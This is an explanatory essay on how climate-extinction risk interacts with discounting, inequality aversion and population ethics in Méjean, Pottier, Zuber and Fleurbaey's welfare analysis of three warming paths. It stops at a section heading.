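# Climate extinction risk, equity and population ethics in the work of Méjean, Pottier, Zuber and Fleurbaey

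## The problem and the welfare measure

Climate economists compare the cost of cutting greenhouse-gas emissions with the harm the cuts prevent. Much of that harm would fall on future people, so the comparison needs a rule for weighing one generation's losses against another's. Between 2017 and 2023, the economists Aurélie Méjean, Antonin Pottier, Stéphane Zuber and Marc Fleurbaey wrote a series of papers on how this comparison changes if warming could also end humanity. Climate policy would then affect how many people ever live, as well as how rich they are. The economists rank policies by the futures that result, using a social welfare function, a formula that assigns each future one number based on who lives and how well.

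### Stern, Nordhaus and the usual trade-off

In the usual framing, a society that cuts emissions consumes less now and suffers less climate damage later. Méjean, Pottier and colleagues (2017), in *Intergenerational equity under catastrophic climate change*, trace this framing to work by William Cline and William Nordhaus in the early 1990s, and note that it treats climate change as slow and reversible. The models also assume that continuing technical progress will make later generations richer. If inequality between generations is bad, this assumption supports delaying climate policy, because people today should not make large sacrifices for much richer descendants, who should pay for the policy themselves. Méjean, Pottier and colleagues (2019), in *When opposites attract*, call this conclusion controversial.

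How much delay it supports depends on the social discount rate, the yearly rate at which economists convert future consumption into present consumption of equal social value. The rate is roughly pure time preference (valuing people's welfare less only because they live later) plus η times the growth rate of consumption. η measures inequality aversion, which is how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. The growth term is included because an extra pound does less good for a rich descendant than for a poorer person today, even if both count equally.

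The Stern Review, which the economist Nicholas Stern led for the British government in 2006, used a pure time preference of 0.1 per cent a year, an η of 1 and long-run growth of 1.3 per cent. Together these give a discount rate of 1.4 per cent, at which £100 of damage a century from now counts as about £25 today. Stern recommended deep, immediate cuts in emissions. Nordhaus (2006), in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change*, replied that this advice depended decisively on the near-zero pure time preference, which he confusingly calls the "social discount rate". He favoured a "climate-policy ramp", with modest cuts now and sharper ones as societies grow richer. He ran DICE, his model of the economy and the climate, under three sets of assumptions to find the source of the disagreement.

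| Assumptions | Pure time preference | η | Best carbon price in 2005, per ton of carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus's own | 3% a year, falling to about 1% over 300 years | 1 | $17 |
| Stern's time preference | 0.1% a year | 1 | $159 |
| Stern's time preference, higher η | 0.1% a year | 2.25 | $20 |

Using Stern's time preference raises the carbon price about ninefold. But if Nordhaus kept that time preference and raised inequality aversion, η, to 2.25, the price would return almost to its original level. So someone who gives the present no priority over the future can still advise delaying climate action, if they are averse enough to inequality and expect their descendants to be rich.

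Nordhaus picked 2.25 because, with such a low time preference, it fits observed returns on capital and saving rates. Broome (2025), in *Philosophy protects the climate*, objects to taking discount rates from markets, since markets reflect only the preferences of people alive now. That seems right, but Nordhaus also has an argument that does not rely on markets. In the Review's growth forecast, average consumption rises from $7,600 a year to $94,000 in 2200, or to $81,000 in its high-damage case. Nordhaus found it hardly "ethically compelling" to cut consumption when it averages $7,600 to prevent that loss.

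### When warming can end humanity

His argument assumes that the rich descendants will exist. Cropper (1976), in *Regulating Activities with Catastrophic Environmental Effects*, had already modelled the alternative. She defined a catastrophe as an unforeseen event that cuts a society's consumption to zero, and distinguished temporary catastrophes from irreversible ones. An irreversible catastrophe ends the planning horizon, leaving no later welfare to add up. Her example was a society that inadvertently exhausts a resource for which it has no substitute. Méjean and colleagues model human extinction in the same way.

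Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, brought catastrophe into the dispute over discounting. He pooled 22 studies of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide and added a rough allowance for the greenhouse gases that warming itself would release. From these he estimated a 5 per cent chance that doubling greenhouse gases would eventually warm the planet by more than 10 °C, and a 1 per cent chance of more than 20 °C. He called these estimates "unbelievably crude", but his argument depends on a "fat tail" rather than on their accuracy. A fat tail means that the probability of extreme outcomes falls off slowly as they get worse. Extra consumption is worth more and more as people approach destitution, and with a fat tail its expected value can become infinite, so cost-benefit analysis gives no usable answer. To get a finite answer,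 Weitzman had to put in a figure for how much consumption society would trade for a lower risk of losing civilisation, and that figure can matter more than the discount rate.

Weitzman imposed the figure from outside. Deriving it requires asking what humanity loses by ending early. Fleurbaey, Méjean and colleagues point out in *How ethical choices shape policies in the context of climate risks?*, a summary of their work, that a climate disaster kills people who might have had children, and so prevents many later people from existing. Economists such as Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck convert deaths in a disaster into an equivalent loss of consumption, using estimates of the value of a statistical life. This method leaves out the people who never come into existence. Ignoring them isn't neutral, because it sets the value of their lives at zero. Once policy changes how many people ever live,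 any complete ranking of policies includes a view on population size, even if it judges each future by its average welfare.

The paper that addresses this first came out in October 2017. The Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford, later reissued it as GPI Working Paper 5-2020, with the text still dated November 2017. *Catastrophic climate change, population ethics and intergenerational equity* (Méjean, Pottier and colleagues, 2020) is the revised version, published in the journal *Climatic Change*. The working paper calls its welfare measures "variable population utilitarian", and the article calls them "number-dampened utilitarian". The article's abstract no longer presents extinction risk as the main driver of the preferred policy, ahead of climate damages, and it now explains why inequality aversion can push policy in either direction. The 2019 draft uses the same measure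 to rank 250 carbon budgets, whereas the 2017 paper compares three emission paths. This work became *Opposite ethical views converge under the threat of catastrophic climate change* (Méjean, Pottier and colleagues, 2023).

### The formula

Suppose first that the date of extinction is known. The welfare of the whole future is then

$$W = N^{\beta}\times\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t} n_t\left[\frac{c_t^{1-\eta}}{1-\eta}-\frac{\bar c^{\,1-\eta}}{1-\eta}\right]$$

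where $n_t$ is the number of people in generation $t$, $c_t$ is what each of them consumes, and $N$ is the number of people in all generations together, from the present one to the last. The bracket is the welfare of one person. Adding up the brackets and dividing by $N$ gives average welfare, and $N^{\beta}$ is the weight on population. Everyone in a generation consumes the same amount, so the only inequality in the formula is inequality between generations. There is no pure time preference. When the date of extinction is uncertain, Méjean and colleagues take the expected value of $W$, which brings in a discount factor of its own.

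The value of one more unit of consumption is proportional to $c^{-\eta}$, where $c$ is consumption and η is inequality aversion. For someone who consumes twice as much, the extra unit is worth half as much if η is 1, a quarter as much if η is 2, and an eighth as much if η is 3. Under the Stern Review's growth forecast, consumption rises about twelvefold by 2200, so a dollar in 2200 is worth about a twelfth as much as a dollar today if η is 1, and less than a hundredth as much if η is 2.

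But η also determines how much a prosperous life is worth compared with a life at the threshold c̄, and this matters as soon as the number of lives can vary. The table measures consumption in multiples of c̄. (At η = 1 the expression in the formula becomes a natural logarithm.)

| Consumption | Welfare at η = 0.5 | Welfare at η = 1 | Welfare at η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
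| 4 | 2.00 | 1.39 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 18.00 | 4.61 | 0.99 |

When η = 2, no life can be worth more than 1, however rich the person is. A life at a hundred times the threshold consumption is worth only about a third more than a life at four times the threshold.

The 2020 article allows two readings of this curve. The formula is utilitarian if the curve describes how well off a person is at a given level of consumption, and prioritarian if consumption itself is the measure of well-being. *Prioritarianism and Climate Change* (Adler and Treich, 2015) defines prioritarianism as giving greater weight to changes in well-being that affect people at lower levels of well-being. Both readings rank policies identically, but choosing η requires evidence about how much money improves lives on the utilitarian reading and a moral judgement about the worse off on the prioritarian one.

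The population weight, β, runs from 0 to 1. Setting β = 1 gives total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's welfare, while β = 0 gives average utilitarianism, which counts only average welfare. Intermediate values give a version of number-dampened utilitarianism, which the economist Yew-Kwang Ng proposed in 1989. With these values, a larger population with the same average welfare increases social welfare, but less than proportionally. At β = 0.5, for example, doubling the population multiplies social welfare by 1.41.

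Take two futures. In A, 10 billion people live with an average welfare of 1.2. In B, 100 billion people live with an average welfare of 1.0. At β = 0, A wins by 1.2 to 1.0. At β = 1, B wins by 100 to 12 (counting people in billions). The two tie when

$$10^{\beta}\times 1.2 = 100^{\beta}\times 1.0,\quad\text{so}\quad 10^{\beta}=1.2,\quad \beta\approx 0.08.$$

Anyone who puts more weight on population size than that should choose B. The figure is so low partly because the averages are close; if B's average were half of A's, the two would tie at about 0.30. Still, a tenfold difference in population is plausible when one future ends within centuries and the other lasts for millennia, so a small departure from the average view can be enough to favour B.

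The consumption threshold, c̄, is the level of consumption at which a person's welfare is zero. At β = 1, adding a person who consumes exactly c̄ leaves total welfare unchanged. The formula needs this zero point because $c^{1-\eta}/(1-\eta)$ is negative at every level of consumption when η is above 1. Without the subtraction, every extra life would lower total welfare, and extinction would count as an improvement.

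At β = 0, the threshold c̄ doesn't affect the ranking, because the formula subtracts the same constant from the average welfare of every future. For β between 0 and 1, the welfare level at which an extra person makes no difference is no longer fixed. In a large population, it is (1 − β) times the existing average. At β = 0.5, adding a person is an improvement only if their welfare is above half the average, and at β = 0 only if it is above the average itself.

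### Hard cases

Total utilitarianism implies that for any population with excellent lives, some much larger population whose lives are barely worth living is better. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. The formula has this implication at β = 1 if c̄ is the level at which life is only just worth living. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Reducing existential risks or wild animal suffering?*, describes a harsher version. A world where a million people are maximally satisfied can rank below one where the same million are miserable and enough extra people have lives barely worth living.

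Lowering β does not remove the problem as long as β stays above 0. $N^{\beta}$ still grows without limit, so a large enough population with low but positive average welfare ranks above a smaller one with high average welfare. A lower β only raises the size required. To rank above a population with an average welfare of 1, a population with an average of 0.01 must be more than 100 times as large at β = 1, 10,000 times at β = 0.5, and 10²⁰ times at β = 0.1. The last ratio may be too large to matter in practice.

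Average utilitarianism avoids the repugnant conclusion but has implications that are arguably worse. If everyone's life is terrible, adding people whose lives are slightly less terrible raises the average and so counts as an improvement. In a happy world, it can be better on this view to add one miserable person than many people with good lives. If ten people have a welfare of 10, adding one person at −1 lowers the average to 9, while adding twenty people at 5 lowers it to 6.7. Similar cases exist at every β below 1, because an extra person then needs more than zero welfare to count as an improvement.

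The average view also makes the value of new lives depend on who else is included in the average. Parfit objected that research in Egyptology cannot be relevant to a decision about having children. The formula excludes the ancient Egyptians because it counts only people from the present generation onwards. This does not affect the ranking of futures when β = 1, since including them would add the same amount to every future. But it can change the ranking when β is below 1, so the choice of starting date needs a separate justification.

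Critical-level utilitarians respond to the repugnant conclusion by setting c̄ above the point at which life is just worth living. A huge population of barely worthwhile lives then has negative value, but so does any generation whose consumption lies between the two levels, even if its members are glad to be alive. On the total view, a future of such generations would be worse than extinction, and adding many of these people could be worse than adding a few who suffer terribly. A higher c̄ also makes extinction a smaller loss. In the 2019 draft, Méjean and colleagues note that extinction is theoretically equivalent to consumption falling to the level at which life is barely worth living, which on the total view is c̄.

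No choice of β reproduces negative utilitarianism, on which only suffering counts, or the procreation asymmetry, on which the misery of a possible life is a reason not to create it but its happiness is no reason to create it. Mogensen considers both positions in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*.

### Other criteria

Méjean and colleagues mention some alternatives in a footnote, but keep the utilitarian form because most of the literature uses it. One alternative is the rank-discounted approach of Geir Asheim and Zuber, which ranks people from worst off to best off and gives each person a fixed fraction of the weight of the person just below them. If the fraction is 0.99, the weights are 1, 0.99, 0.98 and so on, and even an infinite number of people have a total weight of only 100. Adding more barely worthwhile lives therefore cannot increase total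 value without limit, and the repugnant conclusion does not follow. An awkward consequence for climate policy is that if every generation is richer than the last, the weights fall over time much as they would under pure time preference, because ordering people by welfare is then the same as ordering them by date. If warming makes later generations poorer, they get the larger weights.

Fleurbaey and Zuber have worked on criteria that use the equally distributed equivalent, which is the level of consumption that, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual unequal distribution. For two people who consume 1 and 4, it is 2 if η is 1 and 1.6 if η is 2, while the average is 2.5. The value of η affects the equivalent only when consumption is unequal; if everyone consumes 100, the equivalent is 100 for any η. In the utilitarian formula, a higher η reduces the value of a rich life even in a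 perfectly equal world, so a single parameter determines both how bad inequality is and how much it matters that prosperous people exist.

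## Discounting and the value of avoiding extinction

When the date of extinction is uncertain, each possible date gives a different future, with its own number of people. Méjean and colleagues describe the danger with a hazard rate, $p_t$, which is the probability that humanity goes extinct just after generation $t$ if it has survived until then. The probability that generation $T$ is the last is

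$$P_T = p_T\prod_{s<T}(1-p_s),$$

the chance of surviving every earlier hazard but not this one. Expected welfare is the welfare of each possible future times its probability, added up over all values of $T$. Collecting the terms that belong to each generation gives

$$W=\sum_{t}\theta_t\,n_t\,u(c_t),\qquad \theta_t=\sum_{T\ge t}P_T\,N_T^{\beta-1}$$

where $u(c_t)$ is the welfare of one person (the bracket in the earlier formula) and $N_T$ is the number of people who ever live if generation $T$ is the last.

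In a future with $N$ people, each person's welfare has a weight of $N^{\beta-1}$, which is 1 on the total view and $1/N$ on the average view. The expected weight of a member of generation $t$ is $\theta_t$, where the weight is zero in futures that end before that generation is born. $\theta_t$ falls as $t$ rises because later generations exist in fewer possible futures. So it works like a discount factor, even though Méjean and colleagues reject pure time preference.

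Suppose that humanity is equally likely to last for one generation or two, both of the same size. On the total view, the first generation has a weight of 1 and the second a weight of ½. On the average view, the first generation has a weight of 1 if the future is short and ½ if it is long, so its expected weight is ¾. The second generation's is ¼. The first generation therefore counts three times as much as the second on the average view, rather than twice as much, only because each person makes up a larger share of the average when fewer people ever live.

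### The discount rate

One more unit of consumption in generation $t$ adds $\theta_t c_t^{-\eta}$ to expected welfare. Comparing this with the same unit today gives the social discount rate, ρ. Méjean and colleagues define δ by $(1+\delta)^t=\theta_0/\theta_t$ and obtain

$$1+\rho=(1+\delta)(1+g)^{\eta},$$

where $g$ is the growth rate of consumption. This is the exact form of the rule that Stern and Nordhaus argued over, with δ in the place of pure time preference. But δ is no longer a free choice. It follows from the hazard rate and the population weight, β, and since policy changes the hazard, it changes δ as well. A policy that lets the planet warm makes later generations less likely to exist, and so reduces the weight of the harm it does to them.

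A higher β lowers the discount rate. Generation 0 exists in every future, while generation $t$ exists only in the longer ones, so the ratio $\theta_0/\theta_t$ depends on how much weight the shorter futures have relative to the longer ones. Raising β multiplies the weight of each future by a power of its population, which increases the relative weight of the longer futures and so lowers both the ratio and δ.

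The size of this effect depends heavily on which people are counted. The table illustrates this with an example that is not from the papers. It assumes one-year periods, a constant population and a constant hazard of 0.001 a year, and shows the average δ over the first century. The last column adds 900 earlier years with the same population.

| Population weight β | δ, counting people from now on | δ, also counting 900 past years |
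|---|---|---|
| 1 (total view) | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 0.5 | 0.40% | 0.13% |
| 0 (average view) | 1.34% | 0.17% |

On the total view, δ is the hazard rate. On the average view, leaving out the past raises δ about eightfold. With growth of 1.3 per cent and an η of 2, £100 of damage a century from now counts as about £7 today on the total view. On the average view, it counts as £2 if the past is left out and slightly over £6 if it is included.

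Most of the heavy discounting on the average view therefore comes from leaving past people out of the average. If humanity ended this year, this year's people would make up the entire average, and even a small chance of that gives them a great deal of expected weight. When the average already includes nine centuries of past people, adding one more year hardly changes anyone's share. The 1.34 per cent rate also depends on the length of the model's time periods. With 25-year generations it falls to about 0.8 per cent, while the rate that includes past people stays at 0.17 per cent.

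Starting the count today also makes the average view inconsistent over time. In the one-year example, δ is about 17 per cent between this year and next, but only about 0.5 per cent between years 100 and 101. A planner who restarts the count in year 100 will apply 17 per cent to the following year, and so will want to abandon the plan made a century earlier. Counting everyone who has ever lived avoids this, because the count then stays the same as time passes.

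Neither the 2017 paper nor Méjean and colleagues' 2019 draft defends leaving past people out. In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, Tarsney and Thomas (2020) prove that if the population unaffected by our choices is large enough, average utilitarianism comes to rank options as critical-level utilitarianism does. They argue that the real unaffected population may be large enough for this to matter in practice. Past people are part of that population, and in the example, adding more of them pushes δ towards 0.10 per cent at every β.

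An average view can also ignore the past without discounting so heavily. Hurka (1982), in *Average Utilitarianisms*, discusses a version that averages welfare across the people alive at each time and then adds up the averages. If everyone in a generation were equally well off, δ would again equal the hazard rate. Hurka objects that this version would require killing a very happy person whose happiness is below the average. Grill (2023), in *Sum of Averages*, proposes assigning each life to the time it starts, so that an early death doesn't remove the person from the average.

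### The price of survival

Discounting covers only changes in consumption. To compare consumption with survival, Méjean and colleagues define the value of reducing extinction risk as

$$\xi_t=-\frac{\partial W/\partial p_t}{\partial W/\partial C_t},$$

where $C_t$ is the total consumption of generation $t$. It is the amount of consumption that the generation should give up for a very small cut in its hazard rate, per unit of risk removed. The concept comes from earlier work by Antoine Bommier, Bruno Lanz and Zuber, and is close to the figure that Weitzman had to put in from outside. Here the welfare function supplies it.

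The mathematics resembles that of the value of a statistical life, which measures how much people would pay for a small reduction in their own risk of dying. But in this model extinction comes between generations, so generation $t$ lives just as long whether or not it pays to reduce the risk. The benefits go entirely to people who would otherwise never exist. Evidence of what people pay for their own safety, such as the extra wages for dangerous jobs, is therefore of little use in determining ξ.

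If population, consumption and the hazard rate are all constant, the total view gives a simple result:

$$\xi=\frac{n}{p}\cdot\frac{u(c)}{c^{-\eta}}$$

The second fraction is one person's welfare for one year, converted into consumption. The first contains $1/p$, the number of years humanity can expect to last. Surviving this year's hazard is worth more if humanity is otherwise safe, because its expected future is longer. A one-off cut of 0.0001 in the hazard adds 0.1 expected years of human existence if the background hazard, which climate policy cannot change, is 0.001 a year, and a whole year if it is 0.0001.

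If everyone consumes four times the threshold, c̄, and η is 2, a generation should give up 23 per cent of a year's consumption for the cut when the background hazard is 0.001. When the hazard is 0.0001, it should give up 75 per cent, which would take it down to the threshold. These figures come from solving for the exact sacrifice, because ξ gives the value of only very small cuts.

Warming raises the hazard for as long as it lasts, which makes the value of preventing it depend even more on the background hazard. If the background annual hazard is 0.001, a permanent extra hazard of 0.0001 shortens humanity's expected future from 1,000 years to 909, a loss of 91 years. If the background hazard is 0.0001, the same increase shortens the expected future from 10,000 years to 5,000. So when the value of the future is the sum of expected future lives, pessimism about other dangers, such as pandemics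 or nuclear war, weakens the case for preventing extinction by climate change.

On the average view, by contrast, a generation should give up nothing to prevent extinction if consumption is constant, because average welfare is the same however long humanity lasts and ξ is therefore zero. Survival has value only if later generations will be better off and raise the average, and extinction counts as an improvement if they will be worse off. Including past people changes this result too, since a future no richer than the present still raises the average if people in the past were poorer.

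Méjean and colleagues find the effect of η on ξ unclear in general. A higher η lowers the welfare of a prosperous future life relative to one at the threshold, but it also means that a prosperous present generation loses less welfare by paying. Which effect is larger depends on how fast consumption grows.

### Splitting the gain from a stricter policy

For a small change in policy, the welfare test adds the future consumption gained from avoided climate damage to the reduction in each generation's hazard, priced at ξ, for each unit of consumption sacrificed today. It discounts both benefits at ρ. The choice between letting emissions grow and limiting warming to 2 °C is too large for this test because it would change the prices the test uses.

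Méjean and colleagues therefore compare whole futures. Let $i$ be a lax policy and $j$ a stricter one, with consumption paths $c^i$ and $c^j$ and hazard paths $p^i$ and $p^j$. They insert an imaginary future with the strict policy's consumption and the lax policy's hazard:

$$\Delta W=\underbrace{\left[W(c^j,p^j)-W(c^j,p^i)\right]}_{\text{survival gain}}-\underbrace{\left[W(c^i,p^i)-W(c^j,p^i)\right]}_{\text{consumption cost}}$$

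The survival gain is the benefit of a lower extinction hazard with consumption held fixed, and the consumption cost is the loss from lower consumption with the hazard held fixed. The strict policy is better if the gain exceeds the cost. To separate the two, the calculation uses an imaginary future with the strict policy's consumption and the lax policy's hazard. Méjean and colleagues report very similar results when it has the lax policy's consumption and the strict policy's hazard instead.

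Their Proposition 1 concerns a world without climate damages, where cutting emissions reduces the hazard but always lowers consumption. It assumes that consumption rises over time and stays above the threshold, and that the lax policy gives at least as much consumption and at least as high a hazard as the strict one in every period. Under these assumptions, the survival gain and the consumption cost both rise with β and fall with η.

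The results for β follow from the weight on population. A lower hazard shifts probability from short futures to long ones, and a higher β widens the gap in value between them. A higher β also scales up the consumption cost, because that cost falls on large populations. A higher η reduces the value of additional rich generations, but it also reduces the value of the consumption that the strict policy takes from people who are already rich.

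Since the gain and the cost move in the same direction, the proposition doesn't determine which policy is better. Suppose that a higher η reduces the survival gain from 10 to 4 and the consumption cost from 8 to 5. The strict policy then goes from being better by 2 to being worse by 1. If the cost had fallen to 3 instead, the strict policy would still be better. With climate damages, a strict policy can also leave later generations with more consumption than a lax one, so the consumption cost can become a benefit. Méjean and colleagues conclude that they need numerical examples.

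Another problem is that the result for η depends on the unit of consumption, because the proof requires consumption to be above 1. When consumption is measured in dollars a day, the value of a rise from $4 to $8 falls from 0.69 to 0.125 as η rises from 1 to 2. In tens of dollars, the same rise is from 0.4 to 0.8, and its value increases from 0.69 to 1.25. In a 2017 talk on the paper, Méjean and colleagues put the threshold at $2.70 a day, which meets the condition in dollars a day but not in thousands of dollars a year, where it is 0.99.

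Changing the unit multiplies all welfare differences at a given η by the same factor, so it changes neither the ranking of policies nor the ratio of the survival gain to the consumption cost. But the factor is different at each η, so comparing the size of the survival gain at η = 1 and η = 2 is not informative by itself. In the earlier table, the welfare of a life at four times the threshold falls from 1.39 to 0.75 as η goes from 1 to 2. Converted into consumption at the going rate, as in ξ, the value of a year of that life rises from 1.39 years' consumption to 3. Whether inequality aversion makes survival less valuable therefore depends on the measure, and only the comparison with the consumption cost matters for policy.

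The result for β has a milder version of the same weakness, because $N^\beta$ rises with β only if $N$ is above 1. This is harmless as long as the model counts people one by one.

### Attitudes to risk

The total view is neutral about risk to humanity's total welfare because it ranks risky futures by their expected welfare. With constant population and consumption, it ranks 1,000 more years for certain and a coin toss between 500 and 1,500 equally. Many people would prefer the certainty. A β of 0.5 ranks the certain future higher, since it scores 31.6 (the square root of 1,000) and the coin toss averages 30.5. But this risk aversion is a side effect of giving less weight to population size, and it disappears at β = 0 because the length of the future no longer matters.

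Bommier, Lanz and Zuber (2014), in *Models-as-Usual for Unusual Risks*, study a welfare function with a separate parameter for this kind of risk aversion. If $S$ is the sum of welfare up to the collapse of civilisation, their function is

$$U=\frac{1-e^{-\varepsilon S}}{\varepsilon}$$

Each additional unit of $S$ adds less than the one before, so a higher ε means a stronger preference for certainty. They call this the multiplicative model and compare it with the standard additive one, which adds up welfare and discounts it with pure time preference. They set ε so that both models produce the same long-run interest rate when pollution does not affect the risk of collapse. The paths for consumption and capital are then almost identical, so one could hardly distinguish the two models using data on interest rates and saving.

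The models give different results once the risk of collapse depends on the stock of carbon. Bommier and colleagues try a low-risk case, in which tripling the stock adds 0.01 percentage points to the annual risk, and a high-risk case, in which the addition is 100 times as large. In the low-risk case, the optimal policy under the additive model leaves carbon close to where it would be without any policy, while the optimal policy under the multiplicative model keeps it below twice the pre-industrial level. The additive model produces roughly the same path as the latter only in the high-risk case, so switching models has about the same effect as multiplying the added risk by 100.

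That factor appears in the abstract of the first version, Bommier, Lanz and Zuber (2013), and again in 2014. The abstract of the journal article, Bommier, Lanz and Zuber (2015), replaces the number with "much higher value of catastrophic risk reduction". The omission is sensible, because the factor depends on using a pure time preference of 1.5 per cent in the additive model. At 0.1 per cent, the two models lead to nearly the same policy recommendation.

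When consumption and the hazard are constant, the value of reducing risk is proportional to 1 divided by the sum of the hazard and pure time preference in the additive model, and to 1 divided by the hazard alone in the multiplicative model. With a time preference of 1.5 per cent, the multiplicative value is 16 times the additive value if the hazard is 0.001, and 151 times if it is 0.0001.

So the factor of 100 doesn't carry over to the work of Méjean and colleagues. They use no pure time preference, and on the total view their ξ already has only the hazard in the denominator. Under these constant conditions, adding risk aversion would leave ξ unchanged, because a risk-averse planner dislikes early extinction more but also values present consumption more in case extinction comes soon, and the two effects cancel out. But risk aversion would raise the discount rate, which would reduce the present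 value of hazard cuts that come decades after the spending. It may therefore weaken the case for cutting emissions in their model, even though it strengthens the case in the comparison with standard discounting.

Economists disagree about whether society should be risk-averse in this way. Bommier and Zuber find it natural to prefer a known number of deaths to a gamble with the same expected number. Fleurbaey has argued for the opposite preference, because a catastrophe that everyone shares leaves less inequality than a smaller one that kills some and spares others. *Discounting, beyond Utilitarianism* (Zuber and Fleurbaey, 2015) uses criteria based on the equally distributed equivalent, which separate risk aversion from inequality aversion and lead to a modified discounting formula. The 2017 paper leaves that separation to later work.

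## Comparing three climate policies under extinction risk

The theory leaves open whether a stricter policy's survival gains outweigh its consumption losses, so in the 2017 working paper Méjean and colleagues calculated both for three emission paths. They used RESPONSE, an integrated assessment model, which represents the economy and the climate together. It is a compact model of the same type as Nordhaus's DICE and comes from CIRED, a French research centre on the environment and development. *Comprehensive Description of RESPONSE*, by Dumas, Espagne and colleagues, sets out its equations.

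### The model and the emission paths

In the RESPONSE model, output depends on capital, labour and technology. Society spends some output on cutting emissions, loses some to climate damage, saves a fixed share and consumes the rest. Emissions warm the planet, and damage grows with warming. Cutting emissions quickly costs more because technical systems change slowly. Population follows a path that policy cannot alter, so warming affects the number of people only if it causes extinction. The model includes slowing productivity growth because steady growth for thousands of years would make people implausibly rich.

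Economists often use such models to search for the best policy. Méjean and colleagues instead choose the policies in advance and rank the results. They fix the saving rate at 25.8 per cent, the observed world average. The best saving rate actually depends on the ethical view: someone who is very averse to inequality and expects rich descendants would save less. Fixing the rate means that all the views are applied to the same futures, so any disagreement about policy comes from η and β. But an inequality-averse planner can then help the present generation only by skipping emission cuts. If the planner could save less instead, descendants would be less rich, and business as usual might look less attractive.

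The business-as-usual path assumes that past emission trends continue. Méjean and colleagues calibrated it to the middle of the range in the scenario database for the fifth assessment report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). It leads to warming of nearly 5 °C by 2150. The other two paths should limit warming to 3 °C and 2 °C.

Above 1 °C of warming, the yearly probability of extinction is

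$$p(T)=p_0+b\,(T-1),$$

where $T$ is warming since pre-industrial times in degrees. Below 1 °C the hazard is just $p_0$, the background hazard, which Méjean and colleagues set at 0.001. They took this figure from the Stern Review, which used it as a discount rate to allow for the possibility that humanity dies out. On its own it gives humanity a 90 per cent chance of surviving a century. The marginal hazard, $b$, is the yearly risk that each further degree adds, and they try values from 0 to 0.01.

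### Which policy comes first

The table shows the best of the three policies when the model includes ordinary climate damage. The second column expresses $b$ as the extra chance of extinction from a century at 3 °C. "BAU" is business as usual, and η runs from 0.5 to 5 in steps of 0.5.

| b | Added risk, century at 3 °C | β = 0 (average view) | β = 0.1 | β = 1 (total view) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 2 °C for η up to 1; 3 °C from 1.5 to 2.5; BAU from 3 | same as β = 0 | same as β = 0 |
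| 10⁻⁷ | 0.002% | same as b = 0 | 2 °C up to 1; 3 °C from 1.5 to 4; 2 °C from 4.5 | 2 °C, except 3 °C at 1.5 and 2 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.02% | same as b = 0 | 2 °C up to 1; 3 °C from 1.5 to 2.5; 2 °C from 3 | 2 °C |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.2% | 2 °C up to 1.5; 3 °C from 2 | 2 °C | 2 °C |
| 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻² | 2% or more | 2 °C | 2 °C | 2 °C |

If warming cannot cause extinction, the ranking of the three policies depends only on inequality aversion (η), and a higher η favours a laxer policy, as in the usual framing. On the total view, an added extinction risk of 0.02 per cent a century is enough to make 2 °C the best policy at every η. On the average view, the same risk does not change which policy is best, and 2 °C is best at every η only when the risk is about a hundred times as large.

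Moving slightly away from the average view closes most of that gap. At β = 0.1, 2 °C is the best policy at every η once $b$ reaches 4 × 10⁻⁶. With η at 1.5 and $b$ at 10⁻⁶, the best policy is 3 °C for β up to 0.3 and 2 °C from 0.4 upwards. If $b$ doubles, 2 °C is best from β = 0.2. Raising β never favours a laxer policy in these results. Raising η can favour a stricter or a laxer one, as the column for β = 0.1 shows, because it shrinks the survival gain and the consumption cost at different rates.

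The row for $b$ = 10⁻⁷ is less reliable than the others. On the total view, the working paper ranks 3 °C first among the three policies at η = 3.5, but it ranks 2 °C first at the values of η on either side and when it compares the two policies directly. The η = 3.5 entry is treated as a misprint in the table above. At η = 1.5, two of the paper's tables are inconsistent about whether 2 °C or 3 °C is best.

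The paper's conclusion also contains thresholds that its tables contradict. According to the conclusion, the reversal in the effect of η occurs at values of $b$ up to 5 × 10⁻⁴, and climate damages affect the choice of policy up to 3 × 10⁻⁴. In the tables, the reversal is gone by 6 × 10⁻⁶, and damages no longer affect the choice between business as usual and 3 °C at 4 × 10⁻⁶ or above. The most likely explanation is a missed conversion, since some appendix tables label $b$ in per cent per degree, and 5 × 10⁻⁴ per cent is 5 × 10⁻⁶. The discrepancy matters to anyone who reads only the conclusion, because at $b$ = 5 × 10⁻⁴ a century at 3 °C would add almost 9 percentage points to the risk of extinction, and the tables show no ethical disagreement near that level.

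### What ordinary damages add

Méjean and colleagues first leave out climate damages, so that the only benefit of cutting emissions is a lower extinction risk, and compare business as usual with the 3 °C policy on the total view with η at 2. Business as usual is better when $b$ is 0, and the 3 °C policy is better when $b$ is 10⁻⁷ or higher. When they add damages, the 3 °C policy is also better at $b$ = 0, and the other results don't change. They conclude that extinction risk is the main factor in the choice.

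This comparison only weakly supports the claim, because damages alone also put 3 °C ahead. When either of two reasons is sufficient, removing one doesn't show which matters more. Other entries in the tables support the claim better. With the same β and η, damages without extinction risk favour 3 °C over 2 °C, while a $b$ of 10⁻⁶ favours 2 °C with or without damages. For η of 3 or more, 2 °C ranks last with damages alone, but a $b$ of 10⁻⁶ moves it to first on the total view.

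On the average view, damages still change the best policy in some cases. They change it from business as usual to 3 °C when $b$ is 10⁻⁶ and η is 2, and from 3 °C to 2 °C when $b$ is 10⁻⁵ and η is 1.5. When $b$ is 10⁻⁴ or higher, they don't change the best policy. Extinction risk is therefore the main driver if one gives some weight to population size or believes that the risk is fairly high, and otherwise damages matter too.

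The result also depends on how severe the damages are. In the 2019 draft, Méjean and colleagues chose a damage function equivalent to DICE's. The losses fall mainly on people much richer than anyone today, so a high η gives those losses little weight. With a harsher function, damages would presumably have determined the result in more cases.

When $b$ rises from 0.001 to 0.01, the top of the range, so few future people are likely to exist that avoiding damage to their consumption is no longer worth the cost of the cuts. The 3 °C path is still better than business as usual, but only because it makes survival more likely.

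### Why the sum runs for 10,000 years

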